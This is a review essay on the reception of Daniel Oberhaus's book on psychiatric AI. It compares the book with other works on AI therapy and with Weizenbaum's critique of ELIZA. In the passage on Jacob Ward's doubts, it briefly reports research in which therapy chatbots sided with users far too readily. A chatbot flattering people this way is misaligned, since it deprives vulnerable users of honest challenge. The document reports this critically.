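# The Reception of Daniel Oberhaus's "The Silicon Shrink"

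## What the book argues

Daniel Oberhaus's *The Silicon Shrink: How Artificial Intelligence Made the World an Asylum*, published by MIT Press on 4 February 2025, is about the use of artificial intelligence in psychiatry. Oberhaus argues that psychiatrists understand mental disorders too poorly for diagnosis and treatment to be automated, and that trying to automate them spreads psychiatric surveillance to people who were never patients. The book has had little public response, and none of its three known reviews is by a psychiatrist.

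### The author and his subject

Oberhaus is a science writer in Brooklyn and has not worked as a clinician. As a staff writer at the technology magazine WIRED, he mainly covered energy and space, but he also watched a boom in start-ups selling digital mental health care. He later founded HAUS, a communications agency for technology start-ups. His first book, *Extraterrestrial Languages* (2019), was about attempts to communicate with aliens.

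Drayson's (2025) review in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, also titled *The Silicon Shrink*, gives the fullest published account of the book's contents. She reports that Oberhaus's stated starting point is the suicide of his sister Paige ten years earlier. Among Paige's belongings he found a drawing of her diagnoses and troubles in a heap, with the words "NO ONE KNOWS WHAT THIS IS" beside it.

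Oberhaus calls his subject psychiatric artificial intelligence, or PAI, by which he means the use of machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) to detect, diagnose or treat mental disorders. Chatbots that act as therapists are the best-known kind, but PAI also includes programs that scan messages for signs of suicidal intent, software that reads emotions from faces, and apps that try to spot depression from how someone uses a phone. The early chapters, among them "Ones and Zeroes Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest" and "The Paranoid Computer", are largely history. Later chapters cover current products and research projects, and then discuss what governments and companies should do about them.

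### What the symptom lists are for

The argument starts with psychiatry before computers. In Drayson's summary, psychiatry after the Second World War followed psychoanalysis out of the asylum and into the private consulting room, and mental health became something anybody might work on. Meanwhile, psychiatrists took up new drugs and treatments without a theory of why they worked or what bodily faults caused the symptoms. They needed a guide, and the American Psychiatric Association supplied one in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines disorders by lists of symptoms. A patient with enough of the listed symptoms qualifies for the diagnosis. Insurers found these checklists convenient for deciding what to pay for, and the same format later suited programmers.

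In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy* (2025), an episode of a podcast on computer security, Oberhaus says the association wanted lists for one purpose, which was to make clinicians agree. Before the third edition of the manual came out in 1980, one patient might visit two therapists and receive two different diagnoses. No blood test or brain scan could settle the matter, so agreement about symptoms was the best substitute available. Oberhaus says that psychiatry still has no undisputed biological marker for any disorder it treats.

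Researchers call this kind of agreement reliability, the degree to which different clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. Validity is the degree to which a diagnosis picks out a real, distinct condition. A diagnosis can have one without the other, as depression illustrates.

The DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression. The two core symptoms are depressed mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are changes in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowness, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death. A diagnosis requires at least five symptoms, including at least one core symptom, so 227 different combinations meet the requirement.

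- There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight, and 1 to have them all. That makes 256.
- Some of these sets contain neither core symptom, so they don't count. Such a set must draw five or more symptoms from the other seven, which can happen in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways.
- 256 − 29 = 227.

According to a short notice of *The Silicon Shrink* in the American book-review magazine Kirkus Reviews, the book includes the figure of 227 and Oberhaus's count of more than 600,000 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

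Two patients can both meet the symptom count for major depression and share only one item on the list, disturbed sleep. One might have a depressed mood, weight loss, agitation and feelings of worthlessness, and barely sleep. The other might have lost interest in everything, be exhausted, be unable to concentrate, think about death and sleep far too much. Two psychiatrists who work down the list carefully may well agree about both patients, which would make the diagnosis reliable. Whether it is valid depends on whether the patients have the same condition, and the psychiatrists' agreement doesn't settle that.

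Oberhaus compares the situation to treating only the symptoms of flu, which can bring down the fever but leave the virus untouched. He also told SecureTalk that the lists never brought about the agreement they were meant to create, and that in 2013 the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's mental health research agency, stopped accepting them as a sufficient basis for research projects.

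### From checklist to software

A developer who wants a program to recognise depression needs examples to train it on, typically records of many people, each labelled depressed or not depressed. If the labels rest on DSM criteria, the program learns to reproduce DSM diagnoses, along with whatever is wrong with them. It may do this very accurately, but the labels cannot show whether "depressed" was a sensible category to begin with. This is why, in the publisher's description, Oberhaus traces the dangers of PAI less to technological shortcomings than to the use of deeply flawed models of mental disorder on an unprecedented scale.

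Oberhaus's own illustration, on SecureTalk, is a program that recognises cats. Anyone can check its answer by looking at the photograph, and a DNA test could settle a stubborn dispute. But if a program returns "depression", he says, ten psychiatrists asked to check it will give eleven answers. Developers of PAI also face familiar problems that are common to all developers, such as biased data. The difficulty peculiar to psychiatry, he says, is that nobody can define the condition the program is supposed to detect.

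The history chapters trace the difficulty back half a century. At a computing conference in 1972, visitors could try out programs over ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. These included a version of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation therapist, and PARRY, an imitation of a paranoid patient. Kenneth Colby, a medically trained psychoanalyst, had built PARRY on the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's theory that paranoia is a defence against shame. He hoped that psychiatrists could use simulated patients to test their models of mental illness, and perhaps to train therapists. By Drayson's account, Colby concluded from this work that psychiatry had very few models good enough to simulate. He became increasingly critical of the field, especially of the DSM's unreliable categories.

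Oberhaus tells a related story about emotion recognition, software that infers what people feel from their faces or voices. In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman took photographs of faces to Papua New Guinea and asked people who had had little contact with outsiders which emotion each one showed. Their answers matched those of Americans, which seemed to show that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Oberhaus objects that the participants had to choose from a handful of options and could not describe the faces in their own terms. Researchers later used the resulting index of expressions in early facial-recognition projects, and some hoped to infer emotions from faces and then diagnose disorders from those emotions. Oberhaus quotes a British researcher who compares the effort to measuring an object's mass in metres.

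### Why the systems collect everything

Most psychiatric patients see a clinician for at most an hour a week. For the rest of the week, the clinician has only what the patient remembers and chooses to tell. Digital phenotyping is attractive because patients have their phones with them nearly all the time. It means inferring a person's mental state from data their devices record, such as typing speed, scrolling or movement, and it need not use the content of messages. Researchers have also tried call records, location and tone of voice. In an academic account of the idea, *The techno-politics of computing the mind*, Sideri and van Dijk (2025) write that wearable devices can continuously collect data about a patient's daily behaviour and that developers can build software from the results.

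Oberhaus's own term, "swipe psychiatry", is broader and means using people's interaction with phones and similar devices to predict and influence their mental health. (The publisher's description has "swipe psychology", but the chapter title is "Swipe Psychiatry".) Influence is important to the argument. As Drayson explains it, the proposal is to infer people's moods from what they do on a digital platform, then use the content it shows them as a treatment to change those moods.

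The software collects so much data because researchers don't know which behaviors mark the start of a depressive episode. If they knew that slow typing did, for example, an app could record only typing speed. Without that kind of knowledge, the software's answers are hard to check and nothing limits what it records. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 822 transcript* (2025), from a technology podcast, Oberhaus describes developers who gather whatever they can and then look for something that correlates with a diagnosis. A system meant to catch crises also has to monitor people continuously, because a crisis can come at any hour.

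On this view, more precise instruments would not close the gap, because they would give better measurements of something that nobody has defined. Oberhaus's cautionary example is Mindstrong, a digital phenotyping company that Thomas Insel co-founded after running the NIMH for about a decade. It raised $100 million and shut down in 2023, and Oberhaus says it never published data showing that its method worked. He does not treat the whole field as a failure, however. Drayson notes that he cites studies in which smartphone data showed promise for detecting depression, alongside many reasons for distrust.

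### The algorithmic asylum

Oberhaus argues that psychiatric monitoring is no longer limited to patients. Schools, universities, offices and government institutions run suicide-detection software on their computers, and Facebook has used an algorithm to look for suicidal users in the United States. Most of the people being monitored have not asked for psychiatric help, and many may not know that they are being assessed.

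Oberhaus uses the term "psychiatric surveillance economy" for the collection and commercial use of data about emotion, behaviour and thought outside the clinic. The phrase builds on "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for the business of turning records of people's behaviour into profitable predictions. According to the publisher, Oberhaus warns of algorithms that have "escaped the clinic" and subtly manipulate ordinary people's emotions, behaviour and thinking.

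Oberhaus discusses Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that supports people in acute distress by text message. It used AI to move the most urgent messages to the front of the queue, and Oberhaus credits that system with getting help to people in time. But the organisation also let a company with the same founder train customer-service software on supposedly anonymous data from its conversations, in return for a stake in the company. Oberhaus says the people who had written in about killing themselves did not know their words would be used to improve call centres. Drayson mentions that the book also describes psychological support services that leaked their clients' data.

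The asylum of the subtitle is partly a historical comparison, which Oberhaus explained on TWiT. Before the nineteenth century, communities mostly locked mad people away, often in prisons. Reformers then set up asylums to treat them, and for a few decades these did well. But patients kept arriving until the asylums could not cope, and treatment turned back into custody. Oberhaus expects psychiatric software to follow the same course, since it also begins with good intentions and keeps taking in more people. The change is harder to notice this time because software has no walls.

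The result would be an algorithmic asylum, a society in which psychiatric monitoring follows people wherever they are connected. The comparison rests on asylum patients' loss of freedom, privacy, dignity, and agency. Drayson reports much the same losses from the book and applies them to everyone who uses smart devices, since people may become subject to systems they cannot opt out of.

Oberhaus also makes a more speculative point, known only through Drayson's review. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the term "extended phenotype" for the effects that an organism's genes have beyond its body, such as a beaver's dam. By changing their surroundings, organisms also change the conditions under which they evolve. Oberhaus connects this idea with digital phenotyping. If digital platforms now make up a large part of the human environment, then whoever controls them has some power to change human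 beings. According to Drayson, Oberhaus and his sources think the technology is at best vapourware, a product that never really arrives, and at worst a bridge to "soft totalitarianism".

### The remedies

Oberhaus doesn't want to abolish PAI. Kirkus Reviews says he leaves room for machine intelligence to do some good in the future, and the publisher's description says there is still time to change course. His recommendations, as Drayson reports them, would slow the technology down and open it to inspection.

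Clinical trials matter most in mental health, and Oberhaus wants evidence from them before digital health apps are used. Drayson writes that during the pandemic the United States let these apps go on sale without prior trials, so many were already in use when their trials were only starting.

An algorithm is explainable if its makers can show how it reached a result. On SecureTalk, Oberhaus proposed holding algorithms to the standard that already applies to psychiatrists, who must be able to give their reasons for a diagnosis or a prescription. Patients can question those reasons and see someone else if they aren't convinced. The standard would also require psychiatrists not to act on a program's recommendation unless they can explain how the program reached it.

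Open data would let outside researchers test companies' claims about their products, and AI registries would publicly record which systems are in use. Accountability laws would establish who is responsible when someone is harmed by following an algorithm's advice. Oberhaus finds the current rules on this unclear.

He also asks companies and governments to commit to protecting users' privacy and security. In the United States, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers a therapist's notes. It doesn't cover many therapy chatbots, because their makers sell them as "wellness" products and avoid calling them therapists, even where customers use them as therapists.

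## What reviewers, interviewers and readers said

The public record on *The Silicon Shrink* is very small. Two of the three known reviews cover the book alone. Kirkus Reviews (2024) published one before the book came out, and *Leonardo* published the other, by Drayson, in June 2025. The third, an essay by the journalist Becky Ferreira, also covers other books. No review has turned up in *Nature*, *Publishers Weekly*, a daily newspaper or a psychiatric journal. In June 2026, sixteen months after publication, the online bookshop Allstora had only one quotation under "Critical Reviews", from Kirkus.

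Oberhaus told SecureTalk that he started writing the book in 2018 and that most publishers turned it down. On TWiT, he recalled that the big publishers called the subject niche, something for university campuses. Then ChatGPT came out, and people began using it as a therapist.

Podcasters, at least, were interested by early 2025. Besides those two programmes, Oberhaus appeared on the Utah radio station KPCW, whose page for the broadcast, *Is AI running the asylum?* (2025), introduces him largely in the publisher's words. Miranda Melcher, who writes about military integration after civil wars, interviewed him for the New Books Network in *Daniel Oberhaus, "The Silicon Shrink"*, an episode of New Books in Psychology. An Audible listing describes what seems to be a fifth interview. None of the interviewers whose names are known is a psychiatrist, so there is no record of a clinician questioning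 him about his account of psychiatry.

In March 2026 the book's Goodreads page showed 19 ratings, averaging about 3.95 out of five, which is far too few ratings to show what the public thinks.

### Is psychiatry the problem, or the machine?

Kirkus Reviews published an unsigned review online on 24 December 2024, six weeks before the book came out. The reviewer calls the book an "eye-opening exposé" of machines replacing people in a sphere where they probably shouldn't. The review opens and closes with that verdict, but is kinder to the technology in between. The reviewer sees real advantages to PAI in theory, since it can absorb huge amounts of information, find patterns across populations and perhaps notice a crisis before it arrives. The reviewer also links its spread to the fifth of Americans who have anxiety that requires treatment. Oberhaus leaves room for good uses in the future, the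 reviewer notes, but much work remains before anyone hails PAI as "a new miracle cure".

The reviewer identifies two weaknesses of PAI. The first is that software has not been reliable at reading emotions or interpreting what people say. A teenager who fails an exam and says "I'm going to kill myself" may mean it or may be exaggerating. The second is that diagnoses such as depression are products of consensus. Better software could reduce the first weakness but not the second, on which Oberhaus bases his case.

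He put the point bluntly on SecureTalk two months later: "it's psychiatry that has the crisis, not artificial intelligence." He said he loves AI and is rooting for it to succeed in this field, but he called himself an "open sceptic" who asks whether PAI works, whether it is safe and whether it is better than what patients already have. He said he doesn't know the answer to any of the three but, if pressed, would say probably not.

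The Kirkus verdict is a little off. Oberhaus objects to using AI in psychiatry given the current state of the field, and he would presumably drop the objection if that changed. Much of the software he describes also replaces nobody, since no clinician ever timed a patient's scrolling or read everything a school's pupils typed. "Machines replacing people" describes the therapy chatbots well enough, but it leaves out the monitoring, which is the source of the word "asylum" in the subtitle.

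Oberhaus used psychiatry's history to explain on SecureTalk why a field in crisis is a bad place for a new tool. He said that every few decades psychiatry finds something that is supposed to fix it. A century ago it was lobotomy and electric shocks, later it was drugs, and now it is AI. Each came with the same promise and good intentions, and the drawbacks became clear afterwards.

His evidence for the crisis itself is weaker. He said on both podcasts that psychiatry is the only field of medicine in which patients' outcomes have got worse over recent decades. To support this, he cited record rates of suicide, youth depression and drug overdose deaths on SecureTalk. But these figures cover the whole population, including many people whom no psychiatrist has ever treated. Overdose deaths, for example, could rise because street drugs became deadlier, even while treatment improved. He had also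 said moments earlier that diagnoses are probably multiplying because of the way the DSM defines disorders. If he is right, a record rate of youth depression is weak evidence of how patients are doing. The hosts did not challenge his claim about outcomes on either podcast.

Justin Beals, who presents SecureTalk and runs a cybersecurity company, put some of the blame back on AI. He had once built a hiring tool that analysed applicants' writing. He said it always found correlations, but they were the ones anybody would expect from the input data and revealed nothing fundamental about the applicants. He also thought AI developers were bad at establishing how reliable their predictions are, partly because they have put money and years into a product and want it to work. Oberhaus agreed, and added that academic researchers have a similar problem because studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished.

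I think this matters more than either of them let on.

Psychiatry's crisis is not the only source of the problem. Even if psychiatrists agreed on what depression is, developers with the habits Beals described could still sell a poor tool for detecting it.

Leo Laporte, the host of the TWiT programme, challenged Oberhaus by asking why machines should be held to a higher standard than humans. He agreed that the DSM has real problems, and mentioned that it long classed homosexuality as a disorder, but he pointed out that human beings wrote it and that human therapists can be useless or even dangerous. Oberhaus granted that somewhere there is a worst doctor in the world, "and it might be yours."

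This is a serious difficulty for the argument from bad diagnoses. A psychiatrist and a program that rely on the same faulty category will make the same mistake, so the fault gives no reason to prefer the psychiatrist. Oberhaus therefore needs his other two points, scale and accountability. A bad psychiatrist has only so many patients, and those patients can demand reasons, while the law establishes who is responsible. Both are good points, but they concern how institutions use software and would hold even if the DSM were excellent.

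### Surveillance for people's own good

Drayson calls the book "a very useful primer" and says its warnings have "an excellent pedigree". She traces them to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), who warned against systems too simple for what they were supposed to control. Many of the problems Oberhaus describes, such as opaque algorithms and the demand for data, are familiar wherever people apply AI, but she agrees with him that psychiatry makes them worse.

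She also accepts his largest claim, that the threat to autonomy, dignity and privacy reaches well beyond patients. She reasons that AI and modern psychiatry both tend to expand. AI developers want ever more data, and many people now think it normal to track their own moods.

Drayson is more detached about "soft totalitarianism", a fear she attributes to Oberhaus and his sources. A company could steer people's feelings through what their phones show them only if its software worked, so each poor result that Oberhaus reports weakens this fear. The worry about privacy remains, because even software that doesn't work can invade privacy. A school could pull a pupil out of class over a false alarm, and a firm could sell records of people's behaviour that predict nothing. Drayson herself notes that the big technology companies seem ambivalent, and that their mental health projects start and stop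 amid poor evidence and fear of controversy.

Oberhaus would probably reply that people find this kind of monitoring very hard to refuse. He told SecureTalk that surveillance "in the name of your own good" is among the most nefarious ways to lose liberty. On TWiT he gave the example of suicide-detection software in schools, where anyone who raises doubts seems to be in favour of children dying. He called this reasoning the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. He said that nobody knows whether a child the software flagged would have come to harm without it, and that the companies are not forthcoming with data.

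That is a fair complaint about the burden of proof, but it won't persuade everyone. Missing data doesn't show that the software fails, and a parent who thinks monitoring does pupils very little harm may want it in case it works. Oberhaus has to convince that parent that the harm is serious, which is a dispute about privacy rather than psychiatry.

### What users do with the technology

Drayson mainly objects that Oberhaus gives too little weight to users. Historians of technology often count users among the people who decide what an invention becomes, and ELIZA is a good example. Weizenbaum built it to study how people communicate with machines, and he was astonished when they confided in it. Drayson thinks Oberhaus could have taken his argument further in cases like this.

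Oberhaus more or less conceded the point on TWiT, where he said the book doesn't go as far into why people form relationships with chatbots, though he had plenty of material on the subject. His barber discovered ChatGPT in May 2025 and was soon using it for therapy almost daily. At a book festival, a woman told him that her husband, who had rejected therapy for years, had tried ChatGPT instead and was now open to seeing a human therapist. Oberhaus also described a 2014 University of Southern California study, backed by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which veterans talked to a therapist on a screen. Some believed a person was operating it and others believed it was only software. He said the second group disclosed more and got more out of the sessions, but warned that the study had limitations.

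The objection does not weaken the book's argument about diagnosis, because users' ingenuity cannot settle what depression is. It also does little to weaken the argument about institutional monitoring. A pupil whose school installs suicide-detection software is not a user in Drayson's sense, and has little chance to turn the software to some other purpose.

The book's argument has a significant gap when it comes to chatbots. The barber turned ChatGPT into a therapist on his own. It may never give him a diagnosis, in which case the DSM's failings have little bearing on whether it helps him. Oberhaus's remedies would largely not reach him either. A government could require a clinical trial for every mental health app on the market without affecting him, since he isn't using a mental health app.

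Drayson also wonders whether designers could move from systems that control people to systems that use feedback to help people understand and control themselves. She says it wouldn't be fair to expect Oberhaus to have found space for that question.

Drayson's review ends with the hope that users will go on surprising everyone, but users can also surprise inventors in terrible ways, and she gives no reason to expect mostly good surprises. Weizenbaum was appalled by how users surprised him. He feared that once people accepted a machine as good enough, healers would become information processors themselves. On TWiT, Oberhaus brought up the suicide of a young man who had used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions.

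### Better than nothing?

Laporte told Oberhaus that people usually respond to his thesis by asking whether an AI therapist is better than nothing for those who can't afford a human one. Oberhaus first supported this objection, saying that about two thirds of US counties have no practising psychiatrist, that stigma keeps people away, and that friends of his in New York can afford a therapist but still can't get one. Laporte pays $235 an hour for his therapist, and his co-host Paris Martineau, a former colleague of Oberhaus at WIRED, pays a reduced rate of $250. Laporte doubted that there would ever be enough therapists, because few people have the temperament for the work.

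He also had a personal reason to resist the thesis. His daughter, who has bipolar disorder, talks to a chatbot, and he thinks she gets a lot out of it. He would tell her to stop if he thought it was dangerous. But she also has a therapist and a psychiatrist, so her experience is weak evidence about people who have only a chatbot, the group for whom "better than nothing" matters.

(The wording of this exchange needs some care. The programme's transcript is AI-generated and has a gap where Laporte introduces her. The word "daughter" comes from a summary, TWiT's *From ChatGPT to Woebot*, which is also AI-created, with human editing. The summary is shaky on who said what. It credits Martineau with a remark about the emotional weight of therapists' work that the transcript gives to Oberhaus, and it credits Oberhaus with a joke about press releases that Martineau makes first in the transcript.)

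Oberhaus said he wouldn't tell anyone in her position to stop, just as he wouldn't tell them to give up pills that a psychiatrist had prescribed. This was much softer than his opening statement that "we shouldn't be using AI in psychiatry, writ large". One can reconcile the two by reading the opening as advice to institutions and this remark as tolerance towards individuals. Asked later whether there was any safe way to use AI in psychiatry, he gave "an optimistic kind of yes". He was most hopeful about cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. He thinks it lends itself well to software, and said it would be phenomenal if that worked.

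Laporte suggested a more modest machine that only listens and encourages, reasoning that talking is itself part of the cure. The other guest, Jacob Ward, a journalist who has also written a book about AI, had two doubts. He said people need to feel that someone has heard them, though he wondered whether a generation that grew up with chatbots might feel heard by one. He also cited research on flattery in which chatbots were tested on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The chatbots took the writer's side far too readily. Ward said that even a poor human therapist has some training in challenging people. This worry is unrelated to the DSM, and for somebody like the barber it is probably more pressing than any concern about diagnosis.

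Ward was also afraid that if simulated therapists became normal, nobody would be able to work as a human one. Oberhaus said he was "not as worried about that" and moved on without giving a reason. Ward later made the more plausible argument that companies will deploy a million digital therapists before anyone knows whether they work, because that is so much easier than training human ones. He understood the "asylum" as a place where society warehouses people with cheap tools and stops trying to help them. Oberhaus agreed, but then talked about monitoring. Ward's fear is neglect rather than the intrusion that worries Oberhaus, and a policy that relieves one fear could easily feed the other. Spending more on human therapists, for instance, would address Ward's fear but do nothing about software on school computers.

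Oberhaus wanted evidence from the industry, saying "please just show me the data." When people tell him that a chatbot is better than nothing, he asks whether they can prove it, and he says they can't. Yet he then described a study that bears on this question. A company's website had claimed large benefits for students with depression. When he looked up the research behind the claim, he found that the chatbot had done better than a government pamphlet in a two-week study of about 50 college students.

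He told the story to show how far the marketing had gone beyond the science, and it does show that. But a pamphlet is fairly close to nothing, so the study is also some evidence, though small and short-lived, that a chatbot is better than nothing, a claim he had just said nobody could support. His other demand, for proof that a chatbot is at least as good as a human therapist, is much harder to meet. That proof matters to an insurer that hopes to pay for fewer therapists, while someone in a county without a psychiatrist needs to know only whether the chatbot is better than the pamphlet.

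## How the book compares with other books on AI in health care

Becky Ferreira's essay "The ascent of the AI therapist", which MIT Technology Review published in December 2025, is the only known review to discuss *The Silicon Shrink* alongside similar books. She covers four books, including Charlotte Blease's *Dr. Bot* and Eoin Fullam's *Chatbot Therapy*. She calls Oberhaus's book "engrossing" and agrees with him that AI therapy tools can exploit people and spy on them.

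Ferreira also picks out one of Oberhaus's best lines, which compares adding precise behavioural data to psychiatry with "grafting physics onto astrology". An astronomer can work out exactly where Mars was when somebody was born, but that doesn't make the horoscope any better. The comparison is a bit harsh on psychiatry, which, unlike astrology, has treatments that relieve some people's suffering whether or not its categories are sound.

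Ferreira ties "swipe psychiatry" to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, whereas Drayson describes a much broader use of data from people's devices. This difference affects how the book compares with others. Fullam and the sociologist Elizabeth Cotton, whose *UberTherapy* came out in 2025, write mainly about therapy that people sign up for, but many of the people Oberhaus worries about never signed up for anything.

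### Faulty doctors or faulty diagnoses

Blease trained as a philosopher and now works on health informatics at Uppsala University and digital psychiatry at Harvard Medical School. She starts from the failures of human medicine. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, her summary of *Dr. Bot*, she says that medical error kills more than 250,000 Americans a year and that misdiagnosis accounts for about a third of those deaths. In her account, doctors are tired and biased and can't keep up with the research. In Uppsala University's *AI saves more lives than doctors* (2025), an interview about the book, she asks what human limits would remain even in the world's best-funded health system. This question is harder for Oberhaus than whether a chatbot is better than nothing, because hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't remove those limits.

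Blease's evidence on diagnosis does less to undermine Oberhaus's argument. In one study she describes, researchers gave a chatbot 50 clinical cases, ten of them rare conditions. It named nine of the ten rare diseases within eight suggestions and routinely beat the doctors. But the researchers could score its answers only because they already knew what each patient had. With depression, they could have checked only whether the chatbot agreed with psychiatrists. Blease also argues that AI can be more consistent than doctors. If so, software might make psychiatric diagnoses as reliable as the DSM was supposed to make them, but it would not make them more valid.

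Another of her examples is a stronger challenge to Oberhaus's argument. Researchers used AI to predict arthritis pain from knee X-rays. Its predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in pain across race, income and education, compared with 9 per cent for radiologists' assessments. The software predicted how much pain patients were in, which patients can report themselves. A psychiatric program could likewise predict whether someone will be sleeping properly or back at work three months into a treatment, and anyone could check the prediction without first defining depression. Such a program might not work, because psychiatrists have nothing as useful as a knee X-ray to feed into it. But the objection that nobody can define what the software is meant to detect wouldn't apply.

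Blease also thinks people confide more readily in machines. At a hospital in Wisconsin in 1966, the physician Warner Slack tried out a computer that asked patients about their health, and the first patient told him that it was better than "the physicians upstairs". She writes that much research since then has found that patients tell machines more about embarrassing symptoms. Psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them, so this could be an advantage. But it also makes the records more sensitive and more damaging if a company leaks or sells them. Blease accepts that AI "must be balanced with privacy", and she mentions regulation, inequality and lost jobs among her concerns. Her argument works much better for patients who choose to consult a machine than for people whom software monitors without their asking.

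Doctors have reviewed *Dr. Bot*, but not *The Silicon Shrink*. Lehman (2025), a retired GP, admires its "careful scholarship" in *Book review*. The anaesthesiologist Ronald Dworkin is much more hostile in *Dr AI will see you now* (2025). He argues that AI lacks judgement, by which he means the ability to get from a general concept back to the individual case. He thinks it might apply a diagnosis such as ADHD or depression as soon as a patient met the written criteria, without checking whether the diagnosis was any good.

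Dworkin was writing about Blease and doesn't mention Oberhaus, but his worry about diagnoses is close to the one in *The Silicon Shrink*. Dworkin, however, trusts an experienced doctor to see past a doubtful category, while Oberhaus thinks psychiatrists can't agree even with the lists in front of them. Dworkin's main example of judgement comes from an operating theatre, where he found a missing needle because he remembered how angrily a nurse had torn open a bag of supplies. Finding the needle confirmed his hunch, but a psychiatrist has no comparable way to confirm a hunch about a patient's diagnosis.

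### The business of therapy

Fullam, who lectures at Birkbeck in London, blames commerce. *The social life of mental health chatbots* (Fullam, 2024), his doctoral thesis on the same subject as his book, draws on fieldwork in 2022 with a company he calls ReMind. Its chatbot offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and chose from prewritten replies. ReMind's staff used data from its users to write research papers, which helped the company win contracts with employers and health services. It didn't sell the data to advertisers.

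Fullam describes one project on sleep, changing some details to protect the company's identity. Staff searched old conversations for words such as "tired" and "wake up", picked out users who seemed to have sleep disorders, and checked whether their wellbeing scores rose or fell. A state health body later approved the app as a response to chronic sleep problems.

Fullam sums up the arrangement as "Exploitation = treatment = exploitation." He means exploitation in Marx's sense, in which a company keeps the value that other people's activity creates. More users produce more data, which improves both the treatment and the sales pitch, so care and exploitation grow together. He thinks even kind people will end up running the company this way, because investors want a return and rivals want the same customers, and he doesn't accuse the staff of cynicism.

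Fullam admits that this sort of exploitation doesn't feel like exploitation, and a user who sleeps better for free might reasonably wonder what she has lost. His point about how the app keeps its users is easier to accept. CBT began as a short treatment, but a company that needs people to keep coming back has little reason to finish treating them. ReMind's bot sent its users notifications such as "I love talking to you". Fullam calls the drift towards endless treatment inevitable, which seems too strong, since a company could also advertise that its users recovered.

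Fullam's account also complicates Oberhaus's demand that the industry show him the data. ReMind was already producing data, and made some of its money that way. Fullam mentions no comparison group in the sleep project. Without one, nobody could tell whether the app helped or whether people started using it at their worst and would have improved anyway. Oberhaus's proposal for open data would help outsiders find such flaws, but it wouldn't remove the company's reason to design flattering studies.

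Cotton, a trade unionist who has worked as a therapist, describes an "uberization" of therapy in *Algorithmic Defenses Against Thinking*, a 2026 article about her book. In her account, financial aims displaced clinical ones, providers standardised treatment to follow a manual, and then online platforms and AI entered the field. *Psycho-platforms* (Younis, 2026), a therapist's sympathetic review of Cotton's book, gives the British background. In 2008 the National Health Service introduced a programme called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies. It began with a mix of therapies but soon became a short, standard course of CBT, mostly online. Cotton argues that this kind of therapy was easy to automate.

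Oberhaus gives much the same account of diagnosis, in which checklists came before software. But he and Cotton would probably disagree about CBT. He is hopeful about it because it suits software, whereas she thinks therapy lost something important in becoming that simple. She believes the deep work of therapy depends on a relationship with another person, including its frustrating parts. That standard comes from psychoanalysis, and a patient who only wants to stop having panic attacks may be satisfied with less.

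(The "therapeutic Tinder" in New Books Network's *UberTherapy*, a summary of Cotton's book, has nothing to do with swipe psychiatry. It refers to choosing a therapist as one might choose a date.)

Cotton is also suspicious of success rates. She says that British services claim recovery rates of 50 to 75 per cent after sending complex cases elsewhere, and that nobody records how many people fail to get help at all. For example, if 100 people asked for therapy, 40 completed it and 24 of those recovered, the service could report a recovery rate of 60 per cent, although only 24 of the original 100 recovered there. Anyone who asks a company for evidence, as Oberhaus does, would also need to ask about the other 60 people.

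Younis reports that some therapists on British platforms told Cotton they earned as little as £18 an hour, and that 30 per cent of the therapists in Cotton's 2024 survey saw no future in the profession. These figures lend some support to Jacob Ward's fear that human therapists will be unable to make a living, which Oberhaus dismissed on TWiT. They don't show that chatbots are to blame, since these platforms employ people.

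Cotton calls her alternative "RealTherapy" but has not yet worked it out in detail. She invites therapists to stop blaming themselves and start redesigning the business. Younis is more specific and asks for free or affordable therapy, proper pay and sick leave. Oberhaus's proposed algorithm registries and accountability laws would not address any of these concerns.

### Weizenbaum's objection in principle

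Oberhaus, Fullam and Cotton all object to things that could change, at least in theory, but Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had an objection that better science or better business wouldn't remove.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how simple the program was. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", keep the word between them and ask why the user thought it hated them. If it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something earlier in the conversation.

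Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Weizenbaum saw that the speaker was supplying the understanding. Even so, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program. ELIZA didn't diagnose anyone, so it had nothing to do with the DSM.

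Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make psychiatric judgments. *The Limits of Computation*, a paper on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes the passage. He accepted that computers could make such judgments and might sometimes get them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, so progress in AI since then doesn't refute his argument.

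John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that people treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would greatly harm the wider culture.

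Oberhaus also brings up lobotomy, but as an example of a promised fix whose drawbacks became clear later. A careful trial might have caught them. Weizenbaum objects to the treatment even supposing that it works. According to the publisher's description, Oberhaus writes that there is "vanishingly little evidence" that most psychiatric AI systems improve patient outcomes. A program that passed the trials Oberhaus wants and could explain its reasoning would meet most of his demands, but Weizenbaum would still have kept it away from patients.

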